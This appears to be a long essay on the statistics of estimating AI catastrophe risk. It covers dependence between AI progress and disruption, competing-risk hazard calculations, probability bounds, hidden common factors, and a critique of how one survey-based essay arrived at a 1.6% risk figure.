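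### Common causes

AI progress and disruption can also go together because something else drives both. Rivalry between the US and China is the obvious candidate, since it gives each country a reason to build AI faster and makes war more likely. An investment boom can have a similar effect, because the spending brings ASI closer but also means a bigger collapse if investors lose confidence. Stratechery reports that Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors the company kept building what it considered an aggressive amount of infrastructure and then finding that it wanted more. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a scenario that combines the rivalry and the boom, in which China wins control of Taiwan, economic warfare bursts the American AI bubble, and China's AI industry takes the lead by 2030.

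Rivalry and investment booms both produce a positive dependence between fast progress and disruption, but some common causes produce a negative one. A long war in the Middle East raises costs for Taiwan's chipmakers, which slows AI. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggests that the war might also give China an opportunity to attack Taiwan. In that case slow progress and a second war would tend to occur together, even before counting the damage from the second war. The post also says the war could have the opposite effect on China, because an American victory over Iran might give the US more control over China's oil supplies.

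The chain rule applies whether two events are correlated because one causes the other or because they share a cause. For example, in Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, 19 forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion at 10% if China renounces the use of force and 41% if it doesn't. Part of the gap might exist because a public promise would restrain China, and part because only a government that had already given up on war would make the promise. Someone estimating the risk of war can use the two numbers without knowing how much each explanation contributes, but a diplomat trying to extract the promise needs to know, because a promise made under pressure would achieve little if the second explanation accounts for most of the gap.

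### Why the order matters

The LessWrong reply to teradimich said that ASI by 2035 and the absence of disruption were "correlated" but didn't say in which direction. The direction depends on which comes first. A disruption before ASI tends to delay it, while ASI, once it exists, could cause wars, bans or economic collapse.

In 20 of 100 imaginary futures, a disruption occurs by 2030, before any ASI. ASI arrives by 2030 in 4 of those 20 and in 40 of the other 80. Between 2031 and 2035, a first disruption occurs in half of the undisrupted futures that have ASI by 2030 and in a fifth of those that don't.

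| | ASI by 2030 | No ASI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption by 2030 | 4 | 16 |
| First disruption in 2031–2035 | 20 | 8 |
| No disruption by 2035 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 44 | 56 |

An early disruption lowers the chance of ASI by 2030 from 50% to 20%, which is a negative dependence. ASI raises the chance of a later disruption from 20% to 50%, which is a positive dependence. If we ignore the order and count any disruption by 2035, disruption occurs in 24 of the 44 futures with early ASI (55%) and 24 of the 56 without it (43%), which looks like a positive correlation.

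If disruption later occurs in only a quarter of the undisrupted futures with ASI, the 55% falls to 32% (14 of 44) and the overall correlation becomes negative. Early disruption still delays ASI, and ASI still makes later disruption more likely. The sign of the overall correlation only reflects which of these two effects is larger.

As worded, teradimich's second factor, no major disruption to development "before 2035", excludes some futures in which ASI arrives without delay. If ASI arrives in 2031 and sets off a war in 2032, the factor excludes that future because the war is a disruption before 2035. The factor should cover only disruptions that come before ASI. A war that ASI causes belongs with the probability of catastrophe.

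### A diagram of the links

All these links fit in a small diagram in which time runs from left to right. Background conditions, such as rivalry and investment, are on the far left, with arrows to AI progress and to disruption before ASI. AI progress also has an arrow to disruption before ASI, and both have arrows to the arrival of ASI. From ASI, arrows lead to later disruption and to catastrophe. Another arrow goes directly from disruption before ASI to catastrophe, because a war can change how carefully people build the ASI that follows. Splitting disruption into an earlier and a later box keeps the diagram free of loops.

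Each arrow tells the estimator which probabilities to ask for:

| Arrow | Likely sign | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Background conditions to AI progress and to early disruption | Positive for rivalry and investment booms | How likely are fast progress and disruption if rivalry is intense, and if it isn't? |
| AI progress to early disruption | Positive | How likely is a disruption before ASI if progress is fast, and if it is slow? |
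| Early disruption to ASI | Negative for a Taiwan war or a ban, with exceptions | How likely is ASI by 2035 after each kind of disruption, and after none? |
| ASI to later disruption | Positive | How likely is a disruption once ASI exists? |
| Early disruption to catastrophe | Probably positive after a war | How likely is catastrophe if ASI follows a disruption, and if it doesn't? |

The four-number estimate needs two changes as a result. Allowing for disruptions that fast progress provokes lowers the probability of ASI without a disruption from 0.60 to 0.58. Allowing for wars that speed AI up raises the probability of ASI after a disruption from 0.25 to 0.32, if every disruption resembles a Taiwan war. The total is then

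P(ASI by 2035) = 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.64,

compared with 0.65 before. The two corrections nearly cancel, and multiplying by 0.9 × 0.9 gives a risk of 0.52 instead of 0.53.

The last arrow in the table makes little difference with these numbers. Even if ASI that followed a disruption were certain to kill everyone, the total would rise only from 0.52 to 0.53, because just 6% of futures contain both a disruption and ASI by 2035. The arrow would matter far more to someone who thinks that a disruption is likely and that ASI will probably arrive anyway.

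## Working out which event comes first

Multiplying 0.75 by 0.8 understates the chance of reaching ASI, even if the two events are independent, because the 0.8 for "no disruption before 2035" also excludes futures in which ASI arrives first and a disruption follows. If they are independent, the product, 0.6, is the probability that ASI arrives and no disruption occurs at any point in the period. But reaching ASI only requires that it arrive before any disruption, which is more likely.

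How much more likely one event is to come first depends on when each tends to happen. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. In the usual example, a patient can die of heart disease or something else, and whichever comes first rules out the other.

### Hazard rates

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, write it as

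hazard at time t = P(event between t and t + Δt | no event before t) / Δt,

where Δt is a very short interval.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses hazards for the risk that humans lose control of AI, and gives a simple conversion to probabilities. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, and the probability of the event within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the event hasn't already happened. In general, if the hazard adds up to H, the chance of getting through the period without the event is e^(−H). This is because, if the period is divided into n short pieces with a risk of H/n each, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − H/n)^n, which approaches e^(−H) as the pieces get shorter.

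The conversion also works backwards, since H = −ln(1 − p). Take the whole period up to 2035 as one unit of time, and read the 0.75 as the chance of ASI if nothing disrupts development. Then the two hazards are

- a = −ln 0.25 = 1.386 for ASI
- d = −ln 0.8 = 0.223 for disruption

A hazard can be above 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. If the period is the eight years from the start of 2027 to the start of 2035, *a* is 0.173 per year and *d* is 0.028 per year.

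### The chance that ASI comes first

Suppose for now that both hazards are constant, that the events are independent, and that a disruption ends AI development for good. The chance that neither event has happened by time t is

e^(−at) × e^(−dt) = e^(−(a+d)t).

For ASI to come first in a short interval starting at t, neither event can have happened before t, and ASI must then arrive within the interval. The probability of that is e^(−(a+d)t) × aΔt. Adding up all the intervals from 0 to T gives

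P(ASI arrives first and within T) = a/(a+d) × (1 − e^(−(a+d)T)).

The part in parentheses is the chance that either event happens by T, and a/(a+d) is the chance that the first event is ASI. The hazards together determine when the first event happens, and their relative size determines which event it is. *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) recommends thinking about all competing-risks problems this way.

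With T = 1, the sum a + d is 1.609 and e^(−1.609) is 0.20, so

P(ASI first) = (1.386 / 1.609) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.861 × 0.80 = 0.69.

Multiplying by 0.9 × 0.9 gives a risk of 0.56, compared with the original 0.486. The four possible outcomes show where the difference comes from:

| Outcome by 2035 | Probability |
|---|---|
| ASI, and no disruption at any point | 0.60 |
| ASI first, then a disruption | 0.09 |
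| Disruption first | 0.11 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

The simple product keeps only the top row. (The split between the top two rows assumes that ASI leaves the hazard of disruption unchanged, which is doubtful, but their sum of 0.69 doesn't depend on it.)

The table also shows that the 0.25 used earlier for P(ASI by 2035 | disruption) was probably too low. Of all the futures, 0.20 contain a disruption and 0.09 contain a disruption that comes after ASI. So the conditional probability is about 0.45 (0.09/0.20) even if every disruption stops AI permanently. The condition covers a war in 2034 as well as one in 2029, and someone who pictures only the earlier war can easily give too low a number.

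### A disruption that only delays ASI

Few disruptions would end AI development permanently, so suppose instead that a disruption halves the hazard of ASI from then on. It is easiest to calculate the chance that ASI does not arrive by 2035, which can happen in two ways.

1. Neither event occurs. The probability is 0.20, as before.
2. A disruption occurs at some time s, and ASI then fails to arrive in the remaining 1 − s at the lower hazard a/2. Adding up over all values of s gives

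d × e^(−a/2) × (1 − e^(−(a/2+d))) / (a/2 + d) = 0.223 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.916 = 0.073.

The chance of no ASI is therefore 0.273, the chance of ASI is about 0.73, and the final figure is 0.59.

Instead of halving the rate of progress, a temporary ban might stop progress for two years and then let it resume at the old rate or a faster one. In Gan's model, a lab that does no capability research for a year while its computing power keeps growing can then follow its original path, one year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it went back to using half, it could make up some of the lost time. This requires a continuing supply of chips, so it applies to a pause in research but not to a war that destroys TSMC's factories.

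A longer ban could make a later race more or less likely. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarizes an interview with Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, who prefers a moratorium to a pause. A pause implies that development will resume automatically, whereas someone has to argue for lifting a moratorium. Ord accepts that computing power could accumulate during a moratorium, leaving many developers just below the threshold and ready to race. But a moratorium could also become normal and discourage investment, which would make it easier to keep.

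The table applies the same method to several kinds of disruption, ignoring the possibility of a second one:

| Effect of a disruption on ASI | P(ASI by 2035) | Times 0.9 × 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops it until after 2035 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Stops it for four years | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Halves the hazard | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Stops it for two years | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Stops it for two years, then doubles the hazard | 0.75 | 0.61 |
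| No effect | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The results are close because a disruption comes before ASI in only 11% of futures, so even a large disagreement about its effects moves the total by only a few points. The choice of row would matter much more with a higher risk of disruption, such as the 70% chance of a blockade by 2035 that Metaculus forecasters gave.

### Hazards that change over time

The hazard of ASI is surely not constant. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord calculates that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. Dividing each term's figure by the probability still left at its start gives the hazard, which is the chance of arrival in that term if it hasn't happened yet. The hazard is 28%, 49% and 35% for the three terms, so it rises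 and then falls.

If the two events are independent and a disruption is permanent, P(ASI first) lies between 0.60 and 0.75, however the hazards are spread over the period. If ASI could arrive only at the very end, it would come first only if no disruption had occurred during the period, which gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. If it could arrive only at the very beginning, no disruption could come before it, and the probability would be 0.75. If the hazard of ASI instead starts at zero and rises steadily, with the same total, P(ASI first) is 0.66.

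Medical data also suggest that ignoring the competing event usually causes more error than assuming the wrong shape for the hazard. In *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021) compared ways of estimating the risk of 186 types of side effects in 17 clinical trials. A constant-hazard estimate that ignored competing events, such as the patient dying first, was on average twice as large as the best available estimate. When they included competing events, using the formula derived above, assuming constant hazards caused very little error. This is only mildly reassuring, because AI research might speed up in a way that side effects don't.

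### Hazards that affect each other

The assumption of independence is harder to defend than the assumption of constant hazards. If rapid AI progress gives a rival a reason to strike first, as Ord also argues in the interview, the hazard of disruption rises as ASI gets closer. Other causes of war, such as an election in Taiwan, arise at times unrelated to AI progress. Gan similarly divides the risk of catastrophe into danger that accumulates each month and danger that comes with each advance in capability. Slowing AI down adds only to the first kind.

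A forecaster can handle all of this by working through the period in steps and asking, for each step, how likely each event is to come next if neither has happened so far. The chances in this example are invented:

| Years | Neither event so far | ASI next | Disruption next | ASI first | Disruption first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 1.00 | 15% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 2029–30 | 0.82 | 30% | 6% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
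| 2031–32 | 0.52 | 35% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 2033–34 | 0.29 | 35% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Whole period | 0.16 left | | | 0.68 | 0.16 |

This is the chain rule again, applied to time, so the two hazards are free to depend on each other.

A shared cause is harder to handle when nobody can observe it directly. Statisticians call an unobserved multiplier on a hazard "frailty", because some patients are frailer than others in ways doctors can't see. Suppose that half of all futures have an intense rivalry between the US and China, which makes both hazards three times as high as in the other half, and that the overall probabilities are still 0.75 and 0.8. The chance that ASI comes first and by 2035 stays at 0.69, since rivalry speeds up both events equally. If the hidden factor instead triples one hazard in the futures where the other is low, the chance is 0.70.

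Frailty matters more for interpreting a forecast. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of cases, each with a constant hazard, can look exactly like a single falling hazard, because the high-risk cases drop out early. The fall in Kokotajlo's numbers after the next presidential term could therefore reflect an expectation that progress will slow, or only uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Under the second explanation, the numbers fall because the problem is probably hard if transformative AI still hasn't arrived by 2033.

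### Why data on first events can't show dependence

Even with plenty of data, we may not be able to determine whether ASI and disruption are independent. Imagine 100 copies of history that match the table of outcomes: ASI comes first in 69, disruption comes first in 11 and ends AI development, and neither happens in 20. We can't determine from these counts alone how many would have had ASI by 2035 if nothing could disrupt AI development.

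The answer depends on what would have happened in the 11 disrupted histories without the disruption, which nobody can observe. If the events are independent, about 6 of the 11 would have reached ASI, giving the familiar total of 75. If wars broke out because ASI was close, perhaps all 11 would have reached it, giving 80. If disruptions happened only where AI was stagnating anyway, none would have, giving 69. The record of which event came first, and when, can be identical in all three cases.

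Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that for any data on which event came first and when, some set of independent times would produce exactly the same data, however strongly the underlying times depend on each other. Tsiatis took each event's hazard from the data and treated those hazards as if they belonged to independent events. So when a model that assumes independence fits the data well, the fit is no evidence for independence.

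Tsiatis gives an example with two diseases. The chance of escaping the first until age t₁ and the second until age t₂ is

exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − δt₁t₂),

where δ makes the two times dependent. If the first disease were the only risk, the chance of surviving to age t would be e^(−λt). A researcher who assumes independence would calculate e^(−λt − δt²/2) instead. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the true chance of surviving to age 10 is 37%, and the calculated chance is 14%. No amount of extra data of the same kind would reveal the mistake.

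Credit for this result is not entirely clear. Cox had pointed out a version of the problem for two risks in 1959, according to *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2013). Tsiatis also acknowledged an August 1974 talk by David Rose with apparently similar results.

There are ways around the theorem, but they all need something more than first events:

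- **Repeated trials.** Zhao studies AI agents that attempt the same task several times. How often two attempts both succeed helps to separate differences between tasks from changes in the hazard during a task.
- **Outside variables.** Heckman and Honoré showed in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) that data on individual characteristics can overturn the result under certain conditions. Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, uses one variable that affects only the first event's timing and another that affects only the second's. The method also has to assume a particular family of dependence.
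- **Bounds.** Without such assumptions, the data still limit the answer, although *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) calls the usual bounds wide and uninformative. In the 100 histories they run from 69 to 80, which is fairly narrow because disruption rarely comes first.

None of the statistical remedies is available for ASI, because there will be at most one first arrival to observe. Even the data that Tsiatis considered insufficient don't exist. Any claim about whether ASI and disruption are independent therefore has to rest on arguments about causes, such as chip supply and rivalry. Statistical Horizons' *for causal analysis of competing risks* applies the same reasoning to everyday cases. We can probably learn little from a spouse's death about whether the couple would have divorced, but heart disease and cancer may well share risk factors.

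The order of events is easier to estimate than what would happen in a world without disruption. The formula for P(ASI first) is also correct for dependent events, provided that a and d are the hazards when neither event has happened yet. The calculation assumed independence earlier, when it converted 0.75, a forecast for a world without disruption, into a hazard of 1.386 for a world where disruption is possible. Beyersmann and colleagues warn against confusing two such worlds, because the hazard of dying from heart disease does not describe a world in which people can die of nothing else. *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (2013) notes that related diseases may share biochemical pathways that nobody can switch off for one disease alone, so there may be no way to create such a world. Similarly, a world with no risk of war over Taiwan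 would probably have less rivalry in AI.

### When the simple product is close enough

If the two events are independent and disruptions are permanent, the product is too low by exactly the probability that ASI arrives first and a disruption follows before the deadline. This error can't exceed P(ASI) × P(disruption), and with constant hazards it is usually half of that or slightly more. The product is therefore a good approximation when either probability is small. For example, if ASI by 2035 (absent disruption) and disruption by 2035 each have a probability of 0.20, the product is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and the correct answer is 0.18. Few people can estimate either probability precisely enough for a difference of 0.02 to matter.

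The product is also fine if ASI could only arrive near the deadline, or if the only disruption to worry about would come early.

Multiplying the chance of ASI by the chance of no disruption badly underestimates the chance that ASI comes first over long periods, when both events are likely. Suppose someone gives ASI an 80% chance this century if nothing disrupts it, and gives a major disruption a 70% chance. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.3 gives 0.24, but with constant hazards, the chance that ASI comes first is 0.54.

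## Calculating how much dependence changes the answer

The calculations so far have used numbers that nobody has, such as the probability of ASI by 2035 after a war. More often, an estimator has marginal probabilities for ASI and war from different sources, and doesn't know how strongly the two depend on each other. Multiplying these probabilities means assuming independence. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, complain that risk analysts often assume independence because they lack data. One alternative they recommend is to calculate the highest and lowest possible answers.

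### The widest possible range

If teradimich's 0.75 and 0.8 are both marginal probabilities, ASI fails to arrive by 2035 in 0.25 of futures and a disruption occurs in 0.2. Even if these futures never overlap, they make up only 0.45 of the total, so at least 0.55 must have ASI by 2035 and no disruption. At most 0.75 can have this combination, because only 0.75 have ASI by 2035.

For any two events with probabilities p and q, the same reasoning gives

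max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q).

The upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. *Lower and Upper Bounds of the Probability of the Intersection* derives the lower limit from the identity P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B). The last term can't be more than 1, so the joint probability is at least p + q − 1. If that is negative, the limit is zero. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. Marginal Revolution's *The Frechet Probability Bounds* (2015) explains that they hold even if we know nothing about how the events are related.

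The probability can take any value from 0.55, where every disrupted future has ASI by 2035, to 0.75, where none does. Multiplying by 0.9 × 0.9 gives a final figure between 0.45 and 0.61, which could be above or below the disputed 50%.

(This is the risk from ASI that arrives without a disruption, not the total risk from ASI.)

Knowing only the direction of the dependence narrows the range somewhat. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) defines two events as positively dependent if their joint probability is at or above the product of their separate probabilities, and negatively dependent if it is at or below that product. If disruption makes ASI less likely, then ASI and the absence of disruption are positively dependent. Their joint probability is then between 0.60 and 0.75, which puts the final figure between 0.49 and 0.61. This assumes that the 0.8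 covers only disruptions that come before ASI. If it also covers wars that ASI sets off, the dependence could be negative, and the joint probability could again be as low as 0.55.

The bounds also apply to longer lists. If we treat all four of teradimich's numbers as marginals, and read the last as the probability that ASI would leave nobody alive if it were unaligned, the four conditions fail with probabilities 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. These add up to 0.65, so the probability that all four conditions hold is at least 0.35. It is at most 0.75, the smallest of the four numbers. This range is too wide to be much use in an argument about 50%. If every factor were 0.5, the range would be 0 to 0.5.

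### Putting a number on the dependence

An estimator with some idea of how strong the dependence is can do better than this. The coefficient of dependence for two events, which is the same as their correlation r, can be rearranged to give

P(A and B) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

For example, if p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, the product is 0.15 and the square root is 0.229. With r = 0.3, the joint probability is 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.229 = 0.22, almost 50% higher than the product. At this correlation, learning that B happened raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.73.

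In this example, r must lie between −0.65 and 0.65, because the Fréchet bounds limit the joint probability to between 0 and 0.3. If r were 1, the joint probability would be 0.38, which is impossible when B happens only 30% of the time. In general, r can equal 1 only if the two events are equally likely, since each must happen whenever the other does, and it can equal −1 only if their probabilities add up to 1, since exactly one of them must happen every time.

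As a result, r can be small even when the dependence is strong. Pohle and colleagues use data from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, when 197 of 199 vaccinated patients recovered, compared with 139 of 158 unvaccinated ones. The correlation between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, but it couldn't have been higher than 0.28 given how many patients were vaccinated and how many recovered.

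One of the measures that Pohle and colleagues recommend instead is Cole's coefficient, C. For positive dependence, it is the distance from the product to the actual joint probability, divided by the distance from the product to the upper Fréchet bound. In the smallpox data it is 0.83. An estimator can use it in reverse:

P(A and B) = pq + C(min(p, q) − pq).

This only requires a judgment about how far the truth lies between independence and the strongest possible dependence. For example, one assumption in the first calculation was that ASI still arrives in a quarter of disrupted futures. If the overall probability of ASI is 0.75, the joint probability is then 0.70. That is two thirds of the way from 0.60, the value under independence, to 0.75, the value under the strongest possible dependence, so C is 0.67, while r is 0.58. An r of only 0.1 is enough to change the answer to the LessWrong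 argument, raising the final figure from 0.486 to 0.50.

How much a given correlation matters depends on how likely the events are. The table uses two events of equal probability and a correlation of 0.3:

| Probability of each event | Product | Joint probability with r = 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.837 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.037 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 31 |

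Dependence hardly matters if both events are nearly certain, because both will usually happen anyway. If both are unlikely, dependence can affect the estimate more than anything else. So people who multiply several small probabilities to show that a risk is negligible have the most reason to worry about dependence.

### A hidden factor behind several stages

Correlations describe two events at a time, and the dice example in the first section showed that knowing how every pair is related isn't enough to calculate the probability that all three events happen. For longer chains, it is usually easier to ask what might link all the stages.

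Engineers have long had to calculate how much dependence changes their estimates. Ferson and colleagues list causes that can make several parts of a system fail together, including vibration, flooding and fire, and cite a handbook for the claim that such common causes often matter more than random faults. Even parts designed to work independently may fail together in a fire, and the same can happen to several safeguards against AI when they share a cause of failure.

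Suppose that a catastrophe requires three stages, each with a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, the probability of all three is 0.125. But suppose that in half of all possible worlds alignment is fundamentally hard, and each stage has a probability of 0.9, while in the other half it is easy and each has a probability of 0.1. The marginals are still 0.5. The probability of all three is now

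0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365,

almost three times the product. Nearly all of it comes from the hard worlds.

The stages are independent within each kind of world. They depend on each other only because nobody knows which kind of world we are in, so each stage that happens is evidence that the others will happen too. After the first stage, the probability of being in a hard world rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of the second stage rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two stages, a hard world is almost certain, and the third stage has a probability of 0.89. By the chain rule, the probability of all three stages is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.365, the same as before.

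These are large increases, and someone adjusting the probabilities by feel could easily raise them too little. For example, raising the second probability to 0.6 and the third to 0.7 gives only 0.21, even though it seems like a serious attempt at conditioning.

A weaker hidden factor has a much smaller effect:

| Probability of each stage in the two kinds of world | Correlation between any two stages | Probability of all three |
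|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.185 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.365 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If a common factor moves each stage's probability by only 10 percentage points either way, the simple product is nearly right. Pointing out that the stages share a factor is therefore not enough to show that the product is far off.

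A hidden factor can also lower the combined probability. Rivalry between the US and China makes early ASI more likely but makes it less likely that development avoids a war. If two stages each have a probability of 0.9 in half of worlds and 0.1 in the other half, and the third stage has the reverse, the probability of all three is 0.045. That is about a third of the 0.125 we would get by multiplying their average probabilities.

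teradimich's preferred guess, about 0.5 for each of four factors, is much more exposed to this than the upper limits are. The product is 0.06. If the 0.5s are marginals and a hidden factor moves all four between 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of all four is 0.33. That is an extreme assumption, especially since rivalry alone would move the first two factors in opposite directions, but it shows that four 0.5s don't necessarily imply a low risk.

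### Uncertain probabilities that rise and fall together

The same mathematics applies to an estimator who isn't sure what number to write down. Let p be the probability of one stage and q the probability of the next given the first, and suppose that both are uncertain. Write E[p] for the average of p over all the values it might have, weighted by how plausible each one is. The covariance of p and q measures whether they tend to be high together:

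Cov(p, q) = E[(p − E[p])(q − E[q])].

Multiplying out the brackets leaves E[pq] − E[p]E[q], so

E[pq] = E[p]E[q] + Cov(p, q).

Suppose p and q are both 0.9 on one view of AI and both 0.1 on another, and the two views are equally plausible. Each averages 0.5 and their covariance is 0.16, so the probability of both stages is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.41. If learning p wouldn't change the estimate of q, the covariance is zero and the probability, with the same averages, is 0.25, however uncertain p and q are.

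There is some evidence that people's inputs move together. Several researchers who reviewed philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-stage argument for AI catastrophe gave their own probabilities for the stages. A LessWrong writer converted these to log odds and calculated the correlation between each pair of stages across reviewers. Thirteen of the 15 correlations were positive. If each sign were an independent coin toss, the probability of at least 13 positives would be 0.4%.

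The writer said that readers should put almost no trust in this. The 15 correlations all come from the same six columns of numbers, so they aren't independent. Even if chance would rarely produce such a result, chance isn't necessarily an unlikely explanation for it. The writer also wondered whether they would have included the calculation in the post if it had come out the other way. They made some awkward choices in cleaning the data, leaving out one anonymous reviewer and spreading another's combined probabilities evenly over several stages. With only about ten reviewers, a single person who gives high numbers for everything can make most of the correlations positive.

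Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn AIs off if they misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the other cluster, people who thought that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

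The survey has weaknesses too. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program. Field also asked whether people agreed with statements, not how probable they thought each stage of an argument was. Some of the correlation is unsurprising, because people might infer that "catastrophic risks are overstated" from the other beliefs in its cluster.

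What the clusters mean for an estimate is less clear. Someone who thinks AIs will have no goals would reasonably give low probabilities both to alignment remaining unsolved and to unaligned ASI killing everyone. If that person is right about AI, both probabilities should be low, because the same hidden factor affects both. But people also pick up sets of opinions from those around them. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Those who knew the term may have learned something true that bears on several questions, or they may just have spent time with people who worry about AI. In the second case, the correlation between their answers is weak evidence of how the events themselves are related.

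### How one essay got a risk of 1.6%

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) is the best-known attempt to include uncertain inputs in an estimate of this kind. Its author, a health economist who posts as Froolow, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that had said an estimate of 3% would be low enough to change its direction.

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong and similar sites about six stages between the invention of AGI and a catastrophe caused by AGI that humans can't control. Multiplying the average probabilities for the six stages gave 18.7%. Froolow then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each by drawing the probability for each stage from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the six numbers. About half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, about one in 20 were 50% or higher, and the headline average was 1.6%.

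So many of the results are low because one small probability is enough to make the product small, and the others can't raise it because none can exceed 100%. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth stage at 100% leaves that unchanged. Froolow is right about this, and the objections concern what to conclude from it.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. Froolow explains it with an example by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilizations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so finding none isn't surprising. The spread of possible numbers matters here because the question is how likely the number is to be zero. In an estimate of AI risk, the uncertain number is already a probability.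 As one commenter on the essay pointed out, if a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%.

Two separate choices brought the headline figure down to 1.6%. The first was to mix answers from different respondents, which removes any covariance between the stages. The second was to summarize the results with a geometric mean of odds. A geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Froolow applied it to odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25) and converted the result back to a probability. In answering comments, Froolow gave enough figures to separate the two effects:

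| | Each respondent's six answers kept together | Answers mixed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 17.3% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

(Some respondents skipped questions, so the columns don't use exactly the same data.)

Mixing the answers lowers the ordinary average by almost half. The answers to different stages are therefore positively correlated, and ignoring this gives a noticeably lower estimate of the risk. But the choice of average matters much more, because it changes the result by a factor of six or more in either column.

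Another commenter used an extreme example to object to the mixing. Aida gives each of six stages a 10% probability, for an overall risk of one in a million, while Bjorn gives each stage 99%, for an overall risk of 94%. If they are equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. Mixing their answers at random, stage by stage, gives an average of 0.545⁶, or 2.6%, which would make sense only if who is right about one stage were independent of who is right about the others. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for their two overall risks gives a probability of 0.4%.

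Froolow called this the strongest argument against the method, but thought that the correlations in the survey were too weak to change the conclusion. Those correlations were mostly between the question about whether alignment is hard and the other questions. Froolow also preferred 0.4% over the ordinary average of 47% as a summary of Aida and Bjorn's estimates, because the average would be almost the same if Aida's estimate were about 1% instead of one in a million. That is true, but someone who gives Bjorn a 50% chance of being right can't also think that the risk is 0.4%.

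A third commenter illustrates the problem with the geometric mean using a bet. You toss a fair coin and a biased one, and win if both land heads. The biased coin lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and with both equally likely it is 25%. If winning pays $80 and losing costs $20, you gain $5 on average, so you should play. If you used the geometric mean of odds, you would put your chance of winning at about 9% and refuse.

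When several people forecast the same event, the geometric mean of their odds has often been more accurate than the ordinary average, according to a rule of thumb that another commenter quoted. Under the same rule, the ordinary average is recommended for combining models that can't all be true. Froolow's synthetic forecasts fit the second case, because he describes them as worlds we might live in, and the real world can't have both a 1% risk and a 50% risk.

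It might be better to treat the survey answers as forecasts to pool, but then there is no reason to mix them. The respondents also estimated the whole risk directly, and their average was 23.2%, so it is strange to call 1.6% the community's best guess. The 1.6% is also sensitive to extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question.

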